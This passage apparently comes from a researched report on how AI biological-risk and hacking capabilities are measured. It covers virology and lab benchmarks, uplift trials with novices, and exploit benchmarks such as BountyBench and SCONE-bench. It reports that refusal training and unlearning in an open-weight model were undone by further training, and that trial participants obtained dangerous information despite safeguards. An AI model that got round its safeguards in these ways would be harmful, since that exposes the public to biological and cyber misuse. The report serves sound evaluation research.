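All-or-nothing marking also works against the continuous scale that Open Philanthropy had asked for. If a model improves steadily at judging single statements, its score will rise little at first and then quickly. Also reporting the share of statements judged correctly would show the early progress, although guessing would score about 50% on that measure.

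Small details of the format can also affect scores. When Reflection AI ran the virology test, the instructions marked where to put the answer with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the marking software treated their answers as missing. The company removed the sign before marking, because otherwise the scores would partly have measured how models handled the template.

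### Recognising an answer and rescuing an experiment

A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, and the model has to pick it out. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) points out that many people who couldn't name the capital of Laos would choose Vientiane from a list whose other options were London, Paris and Rome. A person in a laboratory has no such list and must first think of the possible explanations.

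Stricter marking doesn't solve this problem. The statements in the virology test name the factors that might matter, so a model may identify the real cause even if it would never have suggested it unprompted.

LABBench2 gives a rough idea of how much the multiple-choice format raises models' scores. Laurent and colleagues replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones, and often made models find the relevant paper or file themselves. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. But they also wrote new, harder questions, so removing the answer options explains only part of the drop.

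Finding a planted error is also different from rescuing a failed experiment. For LABBench2, experts changed a protocol in a way that would clearly spoil the result, such as by altering the incubation temperature, and the model had to name the single error that would explain the failure. It could assume that the text contained such an error. The original LAB-Bench used only published protocols, so a model might even notice that a step differed from the version in its training data without understanding why the step mattered. This is less likely with LABBench2, which includes some unpublished protocols.

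A real failed experiment comes with no such assurances. The protocol may be correct but the cells contaminated, or a beginner may be measuring tiny volumes badly, or both. Someone has to decide what to check, repeat the experiment and interpret a possibly ambiguous result. The ability to find planted errors probably overlaps with the ability to rescue an experiment, as Batalis acknowledges, but a score for the first is only indirect evidence of the second.

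The virology test comes closer to real laboratory work, because its scenarios come from virologists' own experience and many require the model to interpret an image. But each item covers only a single question and answer, as SecureBio's Bryce Cai points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. An expert has also already chosen the relevant details and described them clearly, whereas a novice might leave out the one that mattered. SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring beginners to the point where they can ask such questions. This claim about beginners is plausible, but only trials with human participants can test it.

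Experiments at OpenAI suggest that knowing biology and debugging protocols are partly separate abilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the company's downloadable model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats. It became very good at long written questions but still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, even after extra training on protocols into which another model had inserted errors. Anyone who judged gpt-oss by the written questions alone would have overestimated how much it could help with a faulty protocol.

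This is compatible with o1-preview's near-expert score on LAB-Bench a year earlier, because a model can be close to experts at choosing a correction and well below them at proposing one. According to Laurent and colleagues, OpenAI had also made its own version of the protocol questions without answer options.

### What saturation does to the inference

According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The test was therefore useful mainly for ruling out danger while models still scored low.

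A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to answer. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it beat the human experts on the same questions. Excluding refusals doesn't fully solve the problem, because models refuse different questions and the remaining ones may be easier.

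A model can also score low because of unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. Li and colleagues used it to reduce one model's score on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to chance. When they used the same method to remove hacking knowledge, further training brought the knowledge back. A low score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence about a model that anyone can download and retrain.

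A high score on a saturated test is also uninformative. If dangerous and harmless models would both score about 85% on WMDP, a score of 85% should not change anyone's estimate of how dangerous a model is. The score does not prove that the model is dangerous, and the fact that the test has become easy is not a reason to dismiss the danger.

A score of 52% on the virology test leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the best models already outscore every expert tested, so the human baseline no longer helps to interpret their scores. Some of the test's answers may also be wrong. Each is a consensus among a few virologists, and SecureBio noticed that AI models consistently disagreed with the consensus in some cases. If the models are right in those cases, knowing more virology will lower a model's score on those questions.

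SecureBio also takes the low expert scores to mean that individual virologists often fail to identify the consensus, while models, which have learned from the writing of many experts, are good at it. Identifying the consensus is a useful ability for an adviser, but finding that models do this better is narrower than the headline that AI beats virologists at virology.

High scores matter to developers because low scores had been part of the case for releasing models. Lawrence Chan of the testing group METR told Transformer that companies implicitly relied on poor benchmark results to argue that their models were safe. Buck Shlegeris of the AI control research group Redwood Research predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards work. They can also compare a model with its rivals. Reflection AI rated the biological risk of its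 Beam model as limited, even though Beam scored 52% on the revised virology test, partly because other downloadable models were about as capable. This comparison can show that one more model adds little danger, but not that the models already available are safe.

### Harder tests and the gold standard

The usual response to saturation is to write a harder test, but LAB-Bench shows that this can be repeated without establishing what a high score means. It included 41 "cloning scenarios", multi-step problems about copying and joining pieces of DNA. In 2024 Rodriques thought that high accuracy on them would probably show that an AI system was a valuable assistant to molecular biologists. Models have since passed the human baseline, but that baseline was weak because many of the people tested did not think the problems were worth their time. In 2026 Laurent and colleagues, including Rodriques,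 described the scenarios as multiple-choice questions about a narrow part of each problem and replaced them with tasks that require a complete design.

The new tasks are better, but the standard changed after models had met it. A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog that Ajeya Cotra edits, argued that the same would happen with tests of biological danger. Each time models pass a test, sceptics can reasonably point to something it left out. If a model becomes dangerous, decision-makers may have no test result convincing enough to justify expensive precautions.

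The post proposed first describing a "gold standard" experiment whose result would convince almost everyone, then designing practical tests by working backward from it. In its example, non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have an AI mentor and half have only the internet. Each gets $50,000, a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab, and perhaps three months. They have to find a protocol, buy the equipment and learn the manual skills without help from the organisers.

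The main advantage of this approach is that it makes people say in advance what evidence they would accept. It also shows what a written test leaves out. Someone who starts from the full experiment can write questions about the steps where beginners usually fail, instead of whatever is easy to mark. But people may find it hard to agree even on the gold standard. The post itself raised the questions of who should count as a non-expert, which virus to use, and whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough to justify drastic action.

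Such an experiment would also be slow. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for one week, during which it ran four written tests (the virology test at least ten times) and several tests of AI agents. A week is too short for a three-month trial, whose results might arrive after the company has released a newer model.

The best arguments for written tests are that they are fast and cheap. Anyone can run the same questions under the same conditions on every new model, as SecureBio does for a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies. Li and colleagues suggested that a score above a chosen level could prompt biosecurity experts to examine a model more closely. A test used this way must catch dangerous models and raise few enough false alarms for the experts to investigate, but it does not have to establish that a model is dangerous.

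Written tests have a mixed record so far as early warnings. When SecureBio published the virology test in 2025, it found that the first model to beat the median expert had come out in February 2024, more than a year earlier. LAB-Bench came out when models were well below experts on its protocol questions, but within about two months o1-preview was only about four percentage points behind them. Written tests can give more warning if they exist before models can pass them and if someone has checked which scores correspond to real success in a laboratory.

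## Two trials of whether AI helps novices in biology: on paper and in the laboratory

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people. Researchers give some participants a model and the others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do the same tasks. Earlier trials in biology, including Anthropic's own, often had ten participants or fewer. Two larger trials, both using leading models from mid-2025, appeared in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices written questions and programming tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices do experiments in a laboratory.

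In the trial on paper, novices with AI were more than three times as likely to answer correctly as those without it, but in the laboratory trial they were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concluded that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That may be right, but the trials also differed in their participants, their measures and how easy the tasks were without AI.

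### The written and computer-based trial

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of novices. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and film, spent two months on questions from six written tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Each person alternated between working with AI and working without it, so differences in ability between people mattered less. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long task and were randomly assigned to do it with or without AI. These tasks involved programming for laboratory work or planning a virology project in several stages.

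Participants without AI could search the web but had to avoid AI-generated summaries. Those with AI could also use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. Participants had at least 90 minutes for each written question and up to 13 hours for the virology project. Every half hour they submitted their best guess and said how confident they were. All knew whether they had AI, since there is no placebo for it. The researchers who collected the data did not see the results until they had finished collecting it, and they could not see most of the correct answers.

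AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they grow faster than accuracy does.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the virology test they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts without it. On a similar test about human pathogens, the same three groups scored 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90, so these results don't show that AI makes a novice better than an expert with the same time.

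The virology test also exaggerates what AI adds. Its makers removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, so novices with only the internet were almost certain to do badly. An uplift ratio from such a test applies only to questions that a search engine can't answer, which may be a small part of what a novice needs to know.

The one exception was the virology project, on which novices without AI scored 58.2% and those with AI 53.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect this left less for AI to do, because participants had to interpret the right source rather than find it. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from AI helping novices find information. But this was only one task, and its instructions left out a required section by mistake.

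Nearly all the evidence on written questions comes from ten people, who answered 206 different questions between them. That is enough to compare the two conditions for those ten, but another ten might have used AI quite differently.

### Models that did better alone

On most of the tests with suitable data, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using AI, so the novices would have done better by copying its answers. On a test of molecular biology methods, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Many novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, but they often lacked the knowledge to choose well.

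So a model's own score can overstate how much it helps a novice. But the gap may not last, because a novice could close most of it by trusting the model more. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early. The result is therefore weak evidence that people and models work better together.

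Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, and it includes everyone who gave no sign of difficulty. The same analysis detected AI refusals in the writing of 22% of participants in the condition without AI, which suggests that it made many mistakes.

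### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people to two arms, 77 with AI and 76 with only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half came from biological fields, so they were not typical members of the public. The 127 who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100.

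Together, the five tasks used harmless materials to model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. Active Site gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

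All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were randomly assigned. The internet arm could watch videos and read forums but could not post questions or use AI. The AI arm could do the same but could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Participants knew which arm they were in, but the investigators, the statisticians and the staff who assessed the samples did not. Two coordinators who had no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the two arms' samples together.

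The trial's primary endpoint, or main outcome measure, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Active Site had registered this endpoint before participants began. The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as failures.

| Task | Internet arm | AI arm | Ratio, AI to internet (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
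| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the internet arm succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This result is suggestive, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that one of them would look significant by luck.

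### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four in the AI arm and five in the internet arm. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, and AI would have appeared to help rather than hinder.

Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would succeed, which would have given it a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, whose forecasts came to 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the AI arm. At the internet arm's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success,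 and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The P value for the primary endpoint was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI arm would do at least this well about 76% of the time. The P value is not the probability that AI has no effect.

The interval is more informative. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and the data are compatible with any ratio from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices would succeed with only the internet, the share succeeding with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed, but the trial can't rule out their prediction that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25.

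The laboratory trial can rule out larger effects, at least for these models and participants. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a paper on how to run uplift trials, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend first choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. They also recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude effects beyond a limit set in advance. The laboratory trial gives good evidence of safety if the smallest effect that matters is a fivefold increase, but it was much too small to do so if a doubling would be dangerous.

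### What completion rates hid

Under a pass-fail endpoint, a participant who made one last mistake in a DNA sequence counts the same as one who dropped out in the first week. Because so few people finished, the primary endpoint did not measure most of what participants had achieved.

Hong and colleagues had also registered an intermediate milestone for each task. The AI arm reached it more often in three of the four later tasks. In the RNA task, for example, 14 people with AI and 7 without AI reached the milestone, although only 8 and 5, respectively, completed the task. The AI arm also successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average.

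To see more of the early progress, Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step in assembling DNA. Using a statistical model of how far each person got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

They also pooled the results from all five tasks in a model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. For the three core tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32 because it also used the AI arm's better results in other tasks.

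| Analysis | When chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Before the trial began | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Each task separately | Before the researchers knew who was in which arm | No significant difference |
| Milestones | Before the trial began | AI arm ahead in three of four tasks |
| Time to success | Before the researchers knew who was in which arm | About six days sooner for growing cells |
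| Progress through 22 steps | Exploratory, outside the listed planned outcomes | AI arm ahead at 21 |
| Pooled estimate | After the results were known | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The later analyses deserve less weight than the planned ones, because researchers who already know the results can choose, even unintentionally, a method that makes those results look more interesting. But the results for the planned milestones and the timing are in the same direction as the later analyses, so the choice of method is less likely to explain the apparent benefit.

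The count of 21 steps out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people appear at every step and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. If a few more people in the AI arm started a task, that arm could stay ahead at most of the following steps for that reason alone. The first step was only a participant's own report of having started, and in three of the tasks the second was asking for materials, whether or not they were the right ones. In the DNA task, the AI arm asked for materials sooner than the internet arm but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

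The two arms can rank differently on progress and on completion. In the DNA task, 22 people with AI and 18 without it reached the milestone of one nearly correct product, but only 12 with AI and 14 without it then got both products exactly right. The numbers are small, but Palisade's self-replication study also had this problem of conflicting rankings.

The milestone for producing virus was a poor measure of progress. Ten people in the AI arm met it, but 14 succeeded at the whole task, so meeting the milestone can't have been necessary for success. Hong and colleagues had lowered the threshold for success after the trial, though before they knew who was in which arm, and left the milestone unchanged.

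Step-by-step scoring therefore showed a probable benefit that the completion rate did not show. Its importance for safety depends on whether people who get further in eight weeks would finish if they had longer, and the trial did not follow them beyond that.

### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

One explanation for the low completion rates is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people rarely write down and usually learn by watching someone else. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI changes a great deal if the hard part of making a weapon is finding information, but helps much less, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel, judgement and years of practice.

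Some of what participants reported fits this explanation. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that video is better than text at showing how to keep cells free of contamination or judge whether they look healthy. But the survey compared YouTube with each AI model separately, so it doesn't show that YouTube was more helpful than all the models together. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that it would have helped them.

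The results for growing cells fit less well. This task depends on clean technique and on judging cells by eye, skills that people traditionally learn from a teacher. Yet more than half of the internet arm completed it without one, and of the core tasks it showed the clearest sign of a benefit from AI. The DNA task was the only one that fewer people completed with AI than without it, and it began with work that participants could do entirely on a computer.

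In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined that part of the trial. They used participants' conversations with AI and laboratory notebooks to find out where participants had gone wrong. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the correct pieces of DNA from a set and decide how to join them.

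In the AI arm, 60 people requested materials and 12 completed the task. Their notebooks showed that in their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them, or 41%, succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials, although many of them had also requested incorrect ones. That count implied a success rate of 12 out of 56, or 21%, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

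Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper limit because people who chose the wrong pieces may have been less able on average than those who chose correctly, and so might also have failed at the manual work. The reanalysis also shows that scores for single steps can be wrong. One of the 22 steps, "Requested the correct materials", counted many people who had the right pieces but used the wrong ones.

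The models often gave wrong advice in the conversations, so a lack of manual skill can't be the whole explanation. But the participants' questions may have been part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues expected the models to choose correctly if participants gave them enough information, and found that the mid-2025 models did much worse with poor prompts than newer ones do.

The wrong advice also raises a problem for the written tests. Active Site had chosen its models partly because they scored well on the Virology Capabilities Test and on LAB-Bench's protocol and DNA-assembly questions, yet many people failed to plan a simplified DNA-assembly task with the models' help. This is a clear case where a high score did not carry over to a closely related task, but a single trial can't establish how closely test scores and practical help are related, since that would require models with different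 scores.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes, and concluded that a new trial might show greater uplift. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm (32%) would have completed the DNA task, instead of 12. In the internet arm, 18% completed it.

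The core tasks would still have been difficult. Only 14 people in the AI arm produced enough virus, and four of them also completed the other two core tasks. Even if all 14 had done so, the completion rate would have been 18%. Of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 failed to complete it. So wrong advice probably explains much of the failure in that task, but a lack of practical skill was also a serious obstacle there, and possibly in producing virus too. Better models may also help with some practical problems, such as diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph, but 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image.

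### What a better trial would need

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift trial compare people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They define uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. A second ratio, which they call synergy, divides the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better. On Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, novices with AI scored about half as well as the best model alone, for a synergy ratio of about 0.51. A model alone can't do most of the tasks in an ordinary laboratory, although researchers have shown that AI systems can plan and carry out experiments with automated equipment.

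Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the uplift ratio makes different studies comparable, but the ratio depends heavily on how well people do without AI. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the internet arm succeeded at growing cells, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded. On the virology test, where novices without AI scored 5.1%, it could have reached almost 20. Part of the contrast between the two trials therefore comes from how hard the tasks were without AI, so researchers should report the success rates as well as the ratio.

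By the standard formula, a more precise laboratory trial would need about 440 people in each arm to have a 95% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), which employs one of the trial's authors. At the same cost per participant, the larger trial would cost about $11 million. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so a trial of the original size costs about as much as a leading benchmark, but a trial needs new participants for every new model.

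Using easier tasks would be a cheaper way to get more information. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that requiring success at all three core tasks makes success rare, and that differences are easier to detect on tasks that about half of the participants complete. The drawback is that success at a single task is weaker evidence that someone could complete the whole process. Active Site's trial already left out much of that process. It provided the laboratory and equipment, simplified the DNA task and never required participants to use the product of one task in the next. In these respects it was easier than the "gold standard" experiment that Planned Obsolescence had proposed.

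Other features may have made the trial harder than a real attempt. Participants could work only four hours a day, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. A determined person could take a year and would have more reason to learn how to use AI well. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. It adds that many important threat models involve experts, whose uplift will be considerably harder to measure.

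Trials also take too long to inform most release decisions. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared six months later, the companies had released newer models. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on it for evidence about laboratory uplift, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues discussed trials with more advanced models as future work. The best laboratory evidence therefore concerns models that are more than a year old.

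Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, and running a new trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift is high. This would combine the speed of written tests with the realism of trials, but researchers would need trial results from many models to learn which scores predict uplift. GovAI recommends a new trial every six months. At that rate, researchers would have about ten results after five years, and the early ones would come from models that hardly anyone still used.

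## Hacking tests, from puzzles to real software and live targets

A realistic trial in biology needs a laboratory, dozens of people and several months. Hacking happens on computers, so testers can have a model carry out a complete attack on a copy of a real system in an afternoon, and repeat the test on every new model. Since 2024, testers have moved from puzzles to known flaws in real software, then to simulated company networks and to current products in which nobody has planted a flaw. The tests now resemble real attacks more closely, but they are harder to score, and in 2026 some of them reached people who had no part in the testing.

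### Puzzles with a secret string

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, competition organisers hide a secret string of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program or server. Anyone who produces the flag has solved the puzzle. Cybench, which Stanford researchers released in 2024 with money from Open Philanthropy's call, has 40 of these puzzles from four professional-level competitions.

Cybench measures a puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. At release, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the puzzles without hints, and no model solved one that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The 11-minute limit is more informative than the percentage, which depends on how many easy puzzles the designers included. But the times are only a rough guide to difficulty, because teams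 choose which puzzles to attempt first, and a long time may mean that every team left the puzzle until late. The fastest of many teams is also much quicker than a typical professional.

Flags are useful because a program can check them and nobody can dispute the result. But a captured flag does not show which weakness the solver used, as Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *BountyBench*. They also note that some puzzle collections have contained broken tasks that nobody could solve, and that the test set-up has sometimes introduced weaknesses of its own.

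Puzzles also leave out much of what makes hacking difficult. A competitor knows that a weakness exists and that somebody has made sure it can be found. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a designer at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that puzzles are unrealistic and too simple, and that they rarely include the monitoring a defender would use.

The puzzles soon became too easy for the best models anyway. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each puzzle. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 Slater's team considered such tests "useless". They are useless for comparing the best models with one another, but a puzzle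 can still help to rule out a capability in a small, cheap model that fails it. This matters because many attackers use such models.

### Known flaws in real software

Many organisations pay bug bounties to people who report security flaws in their software. BountyBench uses 40 of these flaws, from 25 open-source systems, with bounties ranging from $10 to $30,485. One flaw was in Lunary, a commercial platform for AI developers, where a missing permission check let one user delete another user's project.

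BountyBench turns each flaw into three tasks. In Detect, the agent gets the software with no hint about what is wrong and has to find and demonstrate a flaw. In Exploit, it gets a description of the flaw and has to produce a working attack. In Patch, it has to repair the flaw without breaking anything else.

To score Detect, the testers run the agent's attack on the flawed software and then on repaired versions. If the attack works on the flawed version and fails on a repaired one, it must have relied on the flaw that the repair removed. Testers can therefore identify which weakness the agent found, which they can't do from a captured flag. However, an agent may get no credit for finding a real flaw that nobody had reported before, because an attack using it would also work on the repaired versions. Such an attack would count only if it also caused damage that a separate check could detect,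 such as deleting data or making the server unavailable.

Zhang and colleagues gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. The best result on Detect was 5 of 40 flaws (12.5%), by OpenAI's o3 running in the company's coding tool, Codex. The best on Exploit was 67.5%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two agents reached 90% on Patch. The large gap between Detect and Exploit shows how much a description of the flaw helped. They also tried intermediate amounts of information, such as naming only the general type of weakness, and agents did better the more information they were given.

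The amount of information works well as a difficulty scale because the flaw stays the same and only the help changes. Different amounts also correspond to different threats. A spy trying to get into a well-maintained system may need a flaw that nobody else knows about, which is closest to Detect with no hints. A criminal looking for businesses that haven't installed last year's updates can start from a public description of the flaw, which is closer to Exploit. A model that scores 12.5% on Detect with no hints and 67.5% on Exploit is therefore much more useful to the criminal than to the spy.

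AI scored better at defence than attack only in commercial tools made for editing code, so the advantage may come more from the tools than from the models. In Codex, for example, o3 scored 90% on Patch and 47.5% on Exploit. The agents that Zhang and colleagues built, which could only type commands, scored between 35% and 60% on Patch and between 37.5% and 67.5% on Exploit. The standard for a repair was also fairly low. A patch passed if the software still worked and one particular attack no longer did, although a different attack on the same flaw might still succeed.

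ExploitGym, a 2026 benchmark, tests one difficult stage of an attack, in which the agent has to turn an input that triggers a flaw into a working attack. Its 898 cases cover ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, which runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases at release (17.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120 (13.4%). Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a technology company's website.

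ExploitGym has 898 cases, so the margin of error on the 17.5% score is about 2.5 percentage points. On BountyBench, 5 successes out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 27%. But ExploitGym is this large because it leaves out the search for the flaw. Siddik warns that scores on ExploitGym and similar benchmarks do not estimate the risk of real-world autonomous attacks.

A model may also have read about known flaws in training, which weakens any test built from them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on another benchmark, ExploitBench, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze. Memory may explain much of this difference, though the newer flaws may also be harder. Testers could check by running an older model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. If it also did much worse on the newer set, difficulty would be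 the better explanation.

### Money as a continuous scale

BountyBench also reports results in dollars, by adding up the bounties for the flaws an agent dealt with. Running in Codex, o3 found five flaws worth $3,720 and repaired 36 worth $14,152. A dollar total has some of the properties that Open Philanthropy wanted from a continuous scale. It has no maximum, it gives more weight to flaws that somebody considered important, and people outside the field understand it.

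But a bounty is what an organisation chose to pay for a report, not a measure of the damage an attacker could do. The largest bounty in the set is about 3,000 times the smallest, but that doesn't mean the flaw was 3,000 times as harmful. A rich company may pay far more for a moderate flaw than volunteers pay for a serious one in software that thousands of businesses rely on. Damage also depends on how many people run the software, what they keep on it and how soon they update it.

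A single large bounty can also dominate the total. The $30,485 bounty is more than twice what o3 earned for all 36 of its repairs. If that bounty counts at full value in the Patch task, o3 can't have repaired the flaw. Repairing it would have raised o3's success rate only from 90% to 92.5% but more than tripled its earnings, to $44,637. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini model also repaired 36 flaws but earned $14,422, so the two agents' ranking by dollars depends entirely on which four flaws each missed.

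Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. A successful attacker takes the money directly, so the dollar figure is closer to real losses. In December 2025 Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Models attacked copies of the contracts in a simulation, and the researchers converted the stolen funds into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the original theft. On the contracts robbed after March 2025, too recent for the models to have learned about in training, Claude Opus 4.5 took the equivalent of $4.5 million.

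About $3.5 million of that came from one contract. GPT-5 also broke into it but took only $1.12 million, because it exploited the flaw in fewer places. The dollar figure captured this difference in skill, which a pass-fail score would have missed. But trends in dollar totals are less reliable when so much depends on one contract, because the total can jump when a single model first breaks into it. This applies to the trend Anthropic reported, in which models' takings doubled about every 1.3 months over a year.

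The choice of contracts matters even more. Every contract in the main set had already lost money to a thief, so the $4.5 million figure doesn't show how profitable it would be to attack contracts not already known to be vulnerable. When the researchers tried 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, the agents found two new flaws worth $3,694 in all. Running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476, so the attacks barely paid for themselves.

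In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, built from about 120 flaws that professional auditors had found. It counts both the share of flaws an agent finds and the awards that auditors received for them, so it is easy to see when one award dominates the total. On the attack tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 72.2% of the time, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5, which was about six months older.

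Cost may be a more useful monetary measure for these tests. A thief compares an attack's cost with its likely return, so as successful attacks get cheaper, more targets become worth attacking. Testers can measure the cost directly, without guessing what a flaw is worth.

### Simulated company networks

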